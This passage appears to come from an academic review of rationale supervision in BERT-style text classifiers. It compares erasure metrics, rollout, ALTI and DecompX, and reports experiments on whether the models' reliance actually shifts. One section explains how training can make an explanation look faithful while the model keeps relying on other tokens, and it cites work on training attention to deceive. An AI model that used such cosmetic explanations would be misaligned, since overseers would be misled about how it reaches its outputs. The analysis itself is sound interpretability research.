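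A more basic problem with using EVAL-X to test rationale supervision is that it scores the highlighted words without running the classifier on them. If supervision makes the explainer highlight "great" instead of an exclamation mark, the EVAL-X score should improve whether or not the classifier still relies on exclamation marks.

### Objectives that include the erasure scores

Some training methods do act on the response to erased text. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, train a classifier together with an extractor, a network that learns from human rationales which tokens to select. The classifier's objective has two extra losses, one on the text without the selected tokens r and one on those tokens alone. The comprehensiveness loss is

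L_comp = max(−m, CE(x) − CE(x without r)) + m

where CE is the cross-entropy loss for the correct label and m is a fixed margin. L_comp falls to zero once removing the rationale raises the classifier's loss by at least m. The sufficiency loss works the same way and rewards a low cross-entropy on the rationale alone. Training therefore optimises almost the same quantities that the evaluation later reports.

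The effect was large on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Chan and colleagues trained one version with a separate extractor and no erasure losses, so the human rationales could not affect the classifier. Its comprehensiveness was 0.142 and its sufficiency 0.255. With the erasure losses, comprehensiveness rose to 0.319, sufficiency fell to 0.167, and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.8%.

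They also replaced the learned extractor with fixed ways of choosing tokens, including random choice and an inverted human rationale that ranks the unmarked words highest. In each row below, training and testing use the same method.

| Tokens erased | Erasure losses in training | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | No | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| Random | Yes | 0.171 | 0.327 |
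| Human rationale | Yes | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Inverse of human rationale | Yes | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.292 | 0.171 |

Training on the words that annotators left unmarked produced about the same comprehensiveness as training on the words they marked. The difference was 0.010, well within the standard deviation of 0.088 over three seeds for the human rationale. After this kind of training, a good comprehensiveness score is not evidence that the erased tokens are valid reasons for the label. A good sufficiency score is harder to get with arbitrary tokens, because the classifier still has to predict the label from the few that remain. On sufficiency, the human rationale did clearly better than the unmarked words.

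With random tokens, both scores were higher than in the first row, which is better for comprehensiveness but worse for sufficiency. A general loss of confidence on incomplete text would raise both. The comparison isn't exact, because the two rows differ in the erased tokens as well as the classifier.

The erasure losses might also change what the model relies on in complete texts. The same parameters process complete and erased texts, so penalizing confident predictions from leftover words could weaken a shortcut in both. But the losses do not require this. The changed and patched models give the same probabilities for "great !", "great" and "!", so they have the same classification loss and the same value for each erasure loss. They differ only on "some !", a complete text, and Chan and colleagues' faithfulness scores don't involve replacing one word with another.

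Chan and colleagues also applied their SST classifiers, without further training, to hate speech, offensive language and irony. The version with a separate extractor and erasure losses classified these texts poorly, with F1 scores between 10 and 36, but its sufficiency was better, at 0.087 to 0.115, compared with about 0.25 for an ordinary classifier explained by integrated gradients. They conclude that faithfulness carries over to new tasks, but a classifier that had only learned to be confident about short fragments would show much the same pattern.

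### Training on randomly masked texts

One proposed repair is to include erased texts in training. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) use a simple case to explain why unfamiliar inputs matter. Suppose BERT learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and an explainer then masks the word to see how the prediction changes. Every masked input is the same mask token, which never occurred in the training data. The prediction for it, and every importance score calculated from that prediction, therefore depends on the random seed and the training settings, although people expect such scores to reflect what the model learned from data.

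This may partly explain why, in the Portuguese hate-speech experiments, SRA's comprehensiveness varied so much across runs while its agreement with human highlights stayed steady, although runs can differ in other ways too.

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to also train on a copy of each text that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. When they removed random tokens at test time, these classifiers' accuracy fell less than that of ordinary ones, by as much as 22.9 points.

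With LIME as the explainer, comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36 on BoolQ and from 0.34 to 0.22 on FEVER. Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that unfamiliar inputs make the scores easier to optimise, so part of an ordinary classifier's score comes from the damage to the text. I would not attribute the whole fall to this effect.

Masked training also forces a classifier to predict from whatever words are left, which may lead it to spread its reliance over more words.

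In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) trained models on texts with every degree of erasure. They left half of each training batch complete and masked the other half at random rates between 0% and 100%. They tested this with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 16 datasets. Average performance on complete texts did not fall, but training needed roughly twice as many passes through the data.

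A fully masked text contains no information except its length, so a sensible classifier should do no worse on it than always guessing the most common label. Ordinary RoBERTa classifiers did worse, while those trained on masked texts matched that baseline. Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test on the networks' internal activations, and masked inputs consistently looked normal only after masked training. Such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that an input is familiar.

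Masked training would correct the patched model's arbitrary response to "!". A masked copy of "great !" keeps the label positive, so if exclamation marks help to predict that label, a probability of 0.500 gives a higher loss than necessary. But the same training would also push the changed model to use the exclamation mark, which it ignores in complete texts, because the mark is the only evidence in the masked copy. The comprehensiveness of "great" would then fall with no change in how the model handles complete texts. Although masked training makes masked inputs familiar, the network can still distinguish them from complete ones and treat them differently.

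Masked training also conflicts with UNIREX, because it rewards predicting the correct label on a text without its rationale, while UNIREX rewards a high loss on that text. The behavior of a classifier trained on both objectives would depend, on such texts, on how its developers weighted the two losses.

To compare classifiers with and without rationale supervision, an experimenter would have to add masked training to both. The result would apply to those two classifiers, but not necessarily to classifiers trained without masking.

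### Removing tokens and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed another fix in 2019. As Hsia and colleagues describe it, the experimenter removes the tokens that an explainer ranks highest from both the training and test texts, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures its performance. Because the new classifier was trained on texts with gaps, a fall in performance is more likely to come from the missing information than from an unfamiliar format.

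Madsen and colleagues object that the method requires a lot of computation, leaks the correct label and tests a different model from the one of interest. It also works poorly when words are redundant. If a review contains both "great" and "superb", the new classifier can learn from whichever word remains, so removing a word that the original classifier relied on may not reduce accuracy. A later version reduces this problem by recalculating importance scores after each round of removal.

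Because this method scores a different model, it can't test whether rationale supervision changed what the original classifier relies on. The original classifier affects the result only through the tokens that its explainer selects. The cosmetic and changed models both highlight "great", so both lead to the same altered texts and the same score. Removing the human rationales instead would also produce the same altered texts for any two classifiers. The method can show whether the marked words contain information about the label that the other words lack, but that is a property of the dataset.

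### Filling the gaps with fluent text

An experimenter can replace removed words with plausible ones, so that the classifier always receives a complete text. Hase and colleagues tested this by having BERT propose the replacements and averaging the classifier's predictions over the completed texts, with more weight on the likelier ones. They compared this infilling with simpler methods by removing random tokens from texts and measuring the accuracy of ordinary classifiers. Accuracy with infilling was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method, which was either a mask token or a setting that stops the network from attending to the removed positions. Infilling also required too much computation to use in masked training.

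Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the inputs are, which puts infilling at a disadvantage. If the filler completes "a truly ___ film" with "terrible", a good classifier should change its prediction, but that change counts as an error against the original label. When the rest of the review is full of praise, the filler may instead restore the original word, "great", which will then appear not to matter.

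The score therefore depends on the filler as well as the classifier. Giving the supervised and unsupervised classifiers the same completed texts makes the comparison fairer. This can also distinguish the changed model from the patched one if the filler happens to insert a neutral word such as "some", but choosing the replacement deliberately avoids relying on chance.

### A definition that names the intervention

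Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, make familiarity part of the definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a particular model, a set of interventions on that model and a tolerance ξ. An explanation has to meet two conditions. Under agreement, its scores must predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance. For the output logit ℓ this means

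|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

where Δℓ is the observed change and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the scores predict. Under validity, the interventions must be ones that the model met in training or that training explicitly prepared it for. The company's own language model learns by restoring masked tokens, so masking a token is a valid intervention for it.

By this standard, deleting words from a post is not a valid intervention on a hate-speech classifier fine-tuned only on complete posts, and the classifier's erasure scores cannot show that an explanation is faithful.

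Validity is still not enough to show a change in reliance. Suppose the patched model learned its response to deletions from erasure losses like those in UNIREX, so that deletion is an intervention it was trained on. An explanation that gives "great" a score of 2 and "!" a score of 0 predicts the effect of either deletion on the logit exactly, so it is faithful with respect to single deletions even at ξ = 0. But it is wrong about replacements. Replacing "great" with a neutral word lowers the logit by 1 instead of 2, and replacing the exclamation mark lowers it by 1 instead of 0. The definition allows this because it makes faithfulness relative to the chosen interventions. Rationale supervision is meant to change how a classifier treats ordinary complete texts, so the intervention that tests it has to leave the text complete.

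## Sentiment classifiers checked with explainers left out of training

Explainers that compute scores from the network's own calculations need only the complete text, so a classifier's odd behaviour on damaged input cannot distort them. In the "great !" example, the gradient identified the cosmetic model even though its attention had moved entirely to "great". Ferreira and colleagues ran the same kind of check on sentiment classifiers. For each classifier, they supervised one explainer during training, then computed scores with that explainer and five others that had not been used to train it. A real shift in reliance should change the scores of the other five too. If only the supervised explainer's scores change, training has probably altered little beyond the displayed explanation.

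The classifier was BigBird-RoBERTa, a transformer built for long texts. It was trained on 6,920 film-review sentences from SST-2, the two-label version of SST, with rationales derived using a heuristic from Carton and colleagues. Ferreira and colleagues chose this model, and mean absolute error as the explanation loss, following Joshi and colleagues, who aimed to improve performance on unfamiliar kinds of text.

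For unfamiliar text, the researchers used full-length film reviews (Movies and IMDB), Amazon reviews of films and television, and Yelp reviews of businesses. Only Movies came with human rationales. For Yelp, they annotated 50 short reviews themselves, mostly by correcting a language model's suggestions. The main results are averages over 15 random seeds.

### Local and global explainers

A local explainer describes a single layer. For example, top-layer attention, averaged over the heads, shows how much the special token at the start attends to each position, but not which input words contributed to that position in earlier layers. A global explainer follows information from the input words through most or all of the network.

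Attention rollout, introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Row i of a layer's matrix A holds the weights with which position i draws on every position. A residual connection also adds each position's old content to the new, so rollout first averages A with the identity matrix I:

Â = 0.5 · A + 0.5 · I

R = Â_L · Â_(L−1) · … · Â_1

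Here L is the number of layers, and the special token's row of R contains the scores of the input words.

Rollout and top-layer attention give different results for the cosmetic model from the "great !" example. Leaving residual connections aside, the model's lower layer has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), because it mixes both cues into the first position. Its top-layer weights are (1, 0). Multiplying those weights by the lower-layer matrix gives (0.5, 0.5), so rollout divides the importance equally between the two tokens, while top-layer attention assigns it all to "great". In the changed model, the lower layer doesn't mix the cues, and rollout gives (1, 0).

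Rollout is still an approximation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as describing propagation through attention, not how the network's internal states evolve. In particular, rollout ignores the values that the attention weights multiply, even though a small weight on a large value can matter more than a large weight on a small one.

ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed, takes the values into account. It splits the vector y that the attention step produces at a position into one part T_j for each source position j, and it scores each part by how close it lies to y:

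c_j = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − T_j‖) / (the sum of this quantity over all positions)

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute sizes of a vector's entries. ALTI then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) object in *DecompX* that reducing each part to a single number at every layer loses information. Their method, also called DecompX, carries the parts themselves through the network. Unlike rollout and ALTI, it also covers the feed-forward networks, which transform each position separately. The curved functions inside these networks do not split neatly into parts, so DecompX replaces each with a straight line through the origin that gives the same output for the text at hand. One version stops at the top layer. The other continues through the classification head, which turns the special token's vector into a score for each label. The word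 scores from this second version add up to the label's score.

Input-times-gradient is global too, because the gradient passes through the whole network. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

Only attention, rollout and input-times-gradient take little enough computation to supervise, so Ferreira and colleagues kept ALTI and DecompX for analysis. ALTI and DecompX also do best on erasure scores. On SST-2 with BERT, Ferrando and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.317 for ALTI and 0.074 for rollout. Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-ranked words at several rates and averaged the fall in confidence, which was 0.627 for DecompX, 0.416 for ALTI and 0.310 for input-times-gradient. Ferreira and colleagues also found that ALTI and DecompX scored highest on their own unsupervised classifiers.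 Ordinary classifiers' responses to masked text are not fully reliable, so these figures support the choice of explainers but do not prove that the explainers' scores are right.

### Joint training

Ferreira and colleagues first minimised the usual sum of the two losses, with λ = 1. The table shows how well each explainer agreed with the rationales on SST-2's development set, which they held out from training. Each row is a training method, and each column is an explainer applied after training. AUC is given as a percentage, so 50 is chance.

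| Supervised explainer | Attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX, no head | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Input-times-gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

Attention supervision raised attention's AUC by 43 points but changed the AUC of rollout, input-times-gradient and both versions of DecompX by 0.3 points or less. In a later study, *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) briefly report a similar lack of transfer to SHAP, another explainer.

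ALTI is the exception. Its AUC rose from 59.0 to 64.5, with standard deviations across seeds of 2.8 and 2.4. Ferreira and colleagues call the rise small, but it is nearly six times its standard error, too large to be seed noise. It probably occurs because ALTI's last matrix is built from the same top-layer attention weights that supervision adjusts. When Ferreira and colleagues trained networks on the attention loss without the classification loss, ALTI's AUC rose to 78.2, while DecompX's fell to 53.0 without the head and 52.0 with it. A change in top-layer attention can therefore raise ALTI's AUC without raising that of DecompX, the more complete explainer.

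Ferreira and colleagues also computed the AUC of attention and DecompX at each layer. Agreement with the rationales rose only at the top. It should have risen in the lower layers too if supervision had changed which information reaches the prediction. They conclude that the network can keep processing unmarked words in lower layers, where the explanation loss does not measure it. The cosmetic model also does this, using two tokens.

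AUC depends only on how marked words rank against unmarked ones, so it can stay the same even if a classifier stops using one unmarked word and starts using another. To detect such changes, Ferreira and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare full rankings. Kendall's τ is the number of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A text of five words has ten pairs, so reversing two of them gives τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

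For each text, the test compared the same explainer's rankings for one supervised and one unsupervised classifier, both picked at random. A second comparison used pairs of unsupervised classifiers with different seeds to measure how much disagreement comes from the seed alone. Attention supervision clearly changed the correlations for attention. For the other explainers, the correlations stayed close to the level for two unsupervised classifiers, both on SST-2 and on the unfamiliar reviews. This rules out a large shift in those explainers' rankings, but not one smaller than the variation between seeds.

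The last two rows of the table don't show a cosmetic change, because even the supervised explanation hardly improved. Supervising rollout barely changed rollout's own AUC, and input-times-gradient gained only 3.1 points.

Part of the reason is that the explanation loss is small. For rollout, it was 0.064 after joint training and 0.032 when Ferreira and colleagues trained on that loss alone. With λ = 1, closing this gap would lower the joint objective by 0.032, so a larger rise in classification loss would outweigh the gain. Ferreira and colleagues also chose λ and the other settings by classification loss, which favours runs that leave the explanation loss high.

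### Forcing the explanation loss down

To find out what happens when training does meet the objective, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a constraint:

minimise L_cls(θ) subject to L_expl(θ) ≤ b

For the training set, they set the bound b to about 1.5 times the lowest explanation loss they could reach when training without the classification loss. They used Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the fixed λ with a multiplier that is adjusted during training to enforce the constraint. They kept the version of each classifier with the lowest classification loss, provided its explanation loss on held-out texts was less than 1.1 times the bound for those texts. None of the joint runs would have met this condition.

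| Supervised explainer, constrained | Attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX, no head | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Input-times-gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

Stronger attention supervision raised attention's AUC further, to 87.6, but both DecompX scores fell slightly, so weak training does not explain the failure to transfer. A network can almost fully satisfy this loss while showing little sign of change in how words contribute to its output.

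Rollout supervision had a much broader effect. The AUC rose for all six explainers, including from 57.5 to 81.3 for DecompX without the head. The rise also appeared throughout the layers.

Ferreira and colleagues explain the contrast through the training gradients. The rollout scores at layer l depend on the internal states at layers l and l − 1 and on the rollout scores at layer l − 1. Their gradient therefore includes a term for the scores one layer down, which includes a term for the layer below that, and so on to the bottom layer. The gradient for top-layer attention has no such term. It still reaches the lower layers through their internal states, but those layers can mix words freely as long as the top-layer weights are right.

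The effect was weaker on unfamiliar text. On the 50 Yelp reviews, the score for DecompX without the head rose from 60.3 to 67.9. On Movies, where the reviews were too long for ALTI or DecompX, the input-times-gradient score barely rose under rollout supervision, from 58.1 to 59.3.

Ferreira and colleagues say that supervising input-times-gradient also affected every explainer, but the evidence for this is weaker. The AUC of DecompX with the head rose by only 2.8 points on SST-2, and it fell from 59.5 to 59.2 on the Yelp reviews. Training was also unstable. Only about one seed in three reached both a low classification loss and a low explanation loss, so the researchers trained extra models to obtain 15 successful ones. The averages cover only those 15 models, so they don't indicate what a developer should expect from a single run.

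A high AUC, even across several explainers, does not show that the classifier uses the marked words well. Networks trained only on rollout's explanation loss scored 83.3 on DecompX without the head and 77.1 with it, about the same as the constrained classifiers. Information from the marked words evidently reached these networks' output, although nobody had trained them to turn it into a correct label.

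### Reliance and performance on unfamiliar text

The table gives the average F1 score for each training method. SST-2 is familiar text, and the other four datasets are unfamiliar.

| Training | SST-2 test | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Joint, attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
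| Joint, input-times-gradient | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Constrained, attention | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Constrained, input-times-gradient | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

Joint attention supervision improved the average on all four unfamiliar datasets, but the gains were modest compared with the spread between seeds. The 2.1-point gain on Movies is about 1.6 times its standard error, and the 0.7-point gain on Yelp is about 2.4 times its standard error.

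Much of the improvement came from fewer bad runs. The standard deviation on Movies fell from 4.4 to 2.4, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that supervised training is less likely to produce a classifier that generalises poorly. Individual predictions may not become more consistent, though. Kamp and colleagues found that attention supervision did not reliably make classifiers trained with different seeds agree more on the same texts.

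The largest gains did not come with the largest changes in the unsupervised explainers, as would be expected if greater reliance on the marked words caused the gains. Joint attention supervision helped most on Movies and Yelp, yet DecompX showed no change on SST-2 or on the annotated Yelp reviews. Constrained rollout supervision changed every explainer's output, but F1 fell on all five datasets.

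Ferreira and colleagues used the variation between seeds as a second test. They plotted each classifier's F1 on unfamiliar reviews against its agreement with the rationales and found no correlation, whether they measured agreement on SST-2 or on the unfamiliar reviews. F1 on SST-2 didn't predict F1 on the unfamiliar reviews either. A developer who picks the classifier with the most human-looking explanations would therefore have no reason to expect better results on new kinds of text.

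These findings are strong evidence that reliance on marked words does not explain the joint gains. They are weaker evidence that such reliance does harm, because the constraint requires an explanation loss close to the lowest attainable, which may itself lower a classifier's general accuracy. With rollout supervision, F1 fell by 3.3 points on the SST-2 test set and by less, about 1.5 to 2.5 points, on the unfamiliar datasets. This looks more like an overall decline in performance than a specific failure to generalise.

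With input-times-gradient, F1 fell by 2.8 points on SST-2 but by 15.2 on Movies, from 91.0 to 75.8, and the standard deviation on Movies rose to 15.1. Movies reviews average 786 tokens and SST-2 sentences about 25, so a constraint that these networks met on short sentences may have had unpredictable effects on long reviews. Because this kind of training is unstable, it is hard to attribute the drop to the marked words themselves.

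A moderate increase in reliance might still help. Ferreira and colleagues trained more classifiers with values of λ from 0 to 100 and plotted the two losses on SST-2. As the explanation loss fell, the classification loss rose, more so for rollout than for attention. But they report F1 on unfamiliar text only for λ = 1 and for the constrained runs. For rollout, one of these settings barely changes the explanation and the other changes it almost as much as possible.

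The constrained attention runs had lower average performance than the unsupervised runs on Movies, IMDB and Amazon, and were only 0.1 points higher on Yelp. Ferreira and colleagues still mark the effect of this training on unfamiliar text as positive in an overview of their results. The attention score was much better, but performance did not clearly improve.

### Disagreement among explainers

Explainers often disagree about the same classifier, which makes it difficult to use other explainers as a check. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients and three other methods and found low agreement overall, especially on transformers and on tasks with two input texts. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) also found little correlation between explainers on a transformer, and gives example texts where the average τ was 0.01 and 0.05, close to the zero expected for unrelated rankings.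 Both papers argue against judging an explainer by its correlation with others. Without a known correct ranking, a low correlation doesn't show which explainer is wrong.

Two explainers can rank the same tokens in opposite orders, even on a very small model. Suppose a classifier computes the logit 0.9g + tanh(3e) for "great !", where g and e are 1 if "great" and the exclamation mark are present and 0 if they are not. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and levels off near one, so with both tokens present, the second term is 0.995 and almost flat. Input-times-gradient gives "great" a score of 0.90 and the exclamation mark a score of 0.03, while DecompX gives them 0.90 and 0.995. If "great" is the rationale, the AUC is 100 for input-times-gradient and 0 for DecompX. Replacing "great" with a neutral token lowers the logit by 0.90, and replacing the exclamation mark lowers it by 0.995,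 so DecompX's scores are correct for this model.

DecompX can be wrong about other models. If the output is tanh(g + e), it equals 0.964 with both tokens present, and DecompX assigns half of that, 0.482, to each. Replacing either token lowers the output by only 0.202, because the other keeps the output close to its maximum. The scores sum to the output but overstate the effect of changing a single word.

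Ferreira and colleagues also took the absolute values of the signed scores from input-times-gradient and DecompX with the head. Their AUCs therefore don't distinguish marked words that count against the label from those that support it. None of these scores measures reliance directly.

The scores of the study's unsupervised classifiers similarly depend on the explainer. For the same networks and rationales, their AUC is 27.9 with rollout and 59.0 with ALTI. Neither number can be taken as a measure of how much these classifiers rely on marked words.

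Ferreira and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by comparing each explainer with itself. A consistent bias in DecompX would affect its scores both before and after supervision, so its disagreement with ALTI would not by itself make those scores differ. Scores also vary with the classifier's random seed, by an amount that depends on the explainer. To account for this, they use classifiers trained without rationale supervision from different seeds as a baseline. Ferrando and colleagues compared ten BERT classifiers that differed only in their initial weights and found that ALTI's scores were more consistent across them than those of gradient methods. A small change in reliance would be harder to detect with a less consistent explainer.

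Finding no change is informative only if the explainer would have detected a change. DecompX scores changed strongly in the constrained rollout runs, which used the same architecture and data, so its flat scores under attention supervision are more convincing than they would be alone. DecompX could still have missed a small effect, or a change that its linear approximations distort.

### Gaming agreement between explainers

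Whether training can raise agreement without changing reliance depends on how much of the network the supervised explainer covers. Raising agreement alone is easy with top-layer attention, because lower layers can mix the old cues into the positions of the marked words. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues even trained attention away from tokens that a model still needed for its predictions.

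Rollout prevents this by tracking how lower layers mix the words, but it still leaves out the values. A one-layer version of the "great !" classifier could have attention weights of 0.95 and 0.05 and values of g/0.95 and 20e. Its logit is then g + e, so it relies equally on both tokens. Without residual connections, as before, rollout gives scores of 0.95 and 0.05, with a mean absolute error of only 0.05 and an AUC of 100. Training could therefore lower rollout's explanation loss by shrinking the weight on an unmarked word and enlarging its value to compensate.

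ALTI would detect compensation through the values. Each token contributes a part of size 1 to a total of 2, so ALTI gives both a score of 0.5. In the constrained rollout runs, ALTI's AUC rose to 87.9, so this kind of compensation cannot account for most of the change. The model could also compensate through the feed-forward networks, which ALTI doesn't cover. DecompX does cover them, and its AUC rose to 81.3. An actual shift in reliance is therefore the most plausible explanation for the rollout runs.

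Some of the six explainers share components, however, so their results are not fully independent. Rollout, ALTI and DecompX all use the attention weights, and ALTI multiplies its matrices across layers in the same way as rollout. Under rollout supervision, the AUC rose by 61 points for rollout, 29 for ALTI, 24 for DecompX without the head, 18 for DecompX with the head and 17 for input-times-gradient. The gains are hard to compare exactly because the explainers started from different AUCs, but the pattern is what we would expect if part of the improvement came from shared components. Input-times-gradient follows the network's overall response instead of combining attention weights. Its rise, and that of DecompX with the head, are therefore better evidence that supervision changed what the model relies on than ALTI's near-match with rollout.

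Supervising input-times-gradient leaves a different way to game the score. In the classifier with the logit 0.9g + tanh(3e), the exclamation mark gets almost no credit because the function is flat near the actual input. Training could reduce the gradient for an unmarked word by moving its contribution into a flat region like this, without making the prediction less dependent on the word. The classification head that Ferreira and colleagues used contains a tanh, which could explain why DecompX with the head responded so little, but they did not test this.

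The scores of an explainer left out of the training objective are harder to inflate than those of a supervised one, because training does not directly optimize them. They can still change as a side effect, as ALTI's probably did under attention supervision. Selecting models by their DecompX scores would weaken the test further, even if DecompX were never part of the loss. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that in image classifiers, too, more plausible explanations are not necessarily faithful.

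### One model and one task

All of these results come from one pretrained network and one task. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to be affected differently, because they regard their questions as inherent to this kind of supervision. That seems right about whether a network can reduce the loss without changing what it relies on, since a local explanation loss leaves lower layers unconstrained whatever the labels are. But how often this happens in training could vary with the model and the data, as the effect on classification did in the experiments of Kamp and colleagues.

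The evidence on unfamiliar text is even more limited. ALTI and DecompX needed too much time or memory for long reviews, so their only results outside SST-2 come from 50 Yelp reviews of at most 151 tokens. Their scores on the Movies reviews, where joint attention supervision had its largest gain and constrained input-times-gradient had its largest loss, are unknown.

Sentiment data also have no agreed list of words that a classifier should ignore. So even if an explainer shows that a classifier now depends more on marked words, on SST-2 it cannot show whether the words that lost influence were bad reasons for the label.

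## Random highlights and planted punctuation in BERT and DeBERTa

An experimenter can plant a cue in the training data to know for certain which cue a sentiment classifier should ignore. Herrewijnen and colleagues did this with film reviews by making the punctuation match the label in part of the training set. They also tested whether the gains that earlier studies credited to human rationales depend on which words the annotators marked.

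### Random words in place of the rationale

Adding an explanation loss changes training in several ways at once. The network has a second objective to satisfy, its parameters follow different gradients, and its developers usually retune the learning rate. Any of these can alter performance, whatever the annotators marked. The random-rationale control keeps all of them and changes only the words. If a text has r marked tokens, the control marks r others at random. (With rationales written as sentences, an experimenter can shuffle them between texts instead.)

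Herrewijnen and colleagues chose their random highlights from outside the annotators' rationale wherever they could, so this control is closer to an inverted rationale than to a random sample. In SST, where the rationale covers 46% of a sentence on average, the control often has to take every remaining word. In the much longer IMDb reviews, the rationale covers 33 of 489 tokens, and the rest surely contains unmarked opinion words, so random highlights can be partly informative there.

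They fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa, a later transformer with a modified attention mechanism, on IMDb, SST, HateXplain and VAST, a set of online comments for or against some topic. They supervised the special token's top-layer attention, averaged over the heads. They compared five explanation losses: squared error, absolute error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the order loss, and attention mass, which adds up the attention on unmarked tokens. The table gives macro F1, the average of the per-label F1 scores, for squared error over three random seeds.

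| Classifier and training texts | No supervision | Random highlights | Human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 500 IMDb reviews | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| BERT, 200 SST sentences | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| BERT, all 6,541 SST sentences | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DeBERTa, 500 HateXplain posts | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| DeBERTa, all 14,102 HateXplain posts | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| BERT, all 519 VAST comments, tested on political tweets | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

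In every row but the first, random highlights produced at least half of the gain. The advantage of human highlights in the first row depends on the loss. With absolute error, random highlights scored 0.92 and human ones 0.81. The stance row uses tweets from another dataset because VAST's test set has only 21 comments, so each comment changes accuracy by nearly five points.

Human highlights sometimes did much better than random ones. With 500 hate-speech posts and the Kullback–Leibler loss, DeBERTa scored 0.71 with human highlights and 0.45 with random ones. The random runs had a standard deviation of 0.16, which suggests that some of them failed to learn the task. BERT trained on the full HateXplain set with the same loss also scored 2 or 3 points higher with human highlights on hate speech from three other sources. Overall, the two kinds of highlights often gave similar results but were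 not interchangeable.

Some of the large gains in small datasets may come from better luck in the hyperparameter search rather than from supervision. A classifier that gives every text the same label has a macro F1 of 0.33 on balanced data, so the unsupervised BERT with 200 SST sentences had learned almost nothing. Herrewijnen and colleagues chose the learning rate and λ for each loss by a search of 20 trials, which sometimes produced poor values. For the unsupervised BERT with 200 hate-speech posts, it chose a learning rate of 0.00000001, far too low for useful training. This problem affects the comparison between random and human highlights less, since the paper lists a single learning rate and λ per loss.

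Some of the printed results are unusable. The BERT table for HateXplain has the same numbers as the SST table, and many DeBERTa rows for random and human highlights are identical, including the standard deviations. These look like copying errors, so the identical rows should not count as evidence that random and human highlights perform equally well.

### Noise and shuffled labels

Herrewijnen and colleagues think the explanation loss adds noise to training, which keeps the network from overfitting (learning peculiarities of the training texts that do not recur elsewhere). This fits the finding that supervision helped most with 100 or 200 texts, where overfitting is easiest.

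To test the idea, they shuffled the training labels. Shuffled labels are unrelated to the texts, so a classifier can lower its training loss only by memorising each text's label. Without rationale supervision, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With the explanation loss, neither model converged during the run, and the loss curves for human and random highlights looked similar.

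So the explanation loss slows memorisation, and which words are highlighted hardly affects how much. It is unclear whether this also produced the gains on correctly labelled texts. A more direct test would check whether a standard remedy for overfitting that uses no highlights produces the same gains. The study comes close with a loss that uses no highlights and favours attention that is spread evenly over the text, but models trained with it mostly performed like models trained without rationale supervision. Adding an objective for the attention weights is therefore not enough to produce the gains reliably.

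Differences in learning rate also complicate the shuffled-label test, which used absolute error as the supervision loss for DeBERTa. With 500 IMDb reviews, the search chose a learning rate for DeBERTa that was half as high with this loss as without supervision. If the test kept these rates, the lower one would have slowed memorisation by itself. BERT's two rates were closer, at 0.00008 and 0.0001, so its result is less easily explained by the learning rate.

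If the noise account is right, rationale supervision can improve F1 without making a classifier rely more on the marked words. That would also fit the sentiment experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, where F1 rose slightly but the unsupervised explainers barely changed.

### SHAP scores and classification performance

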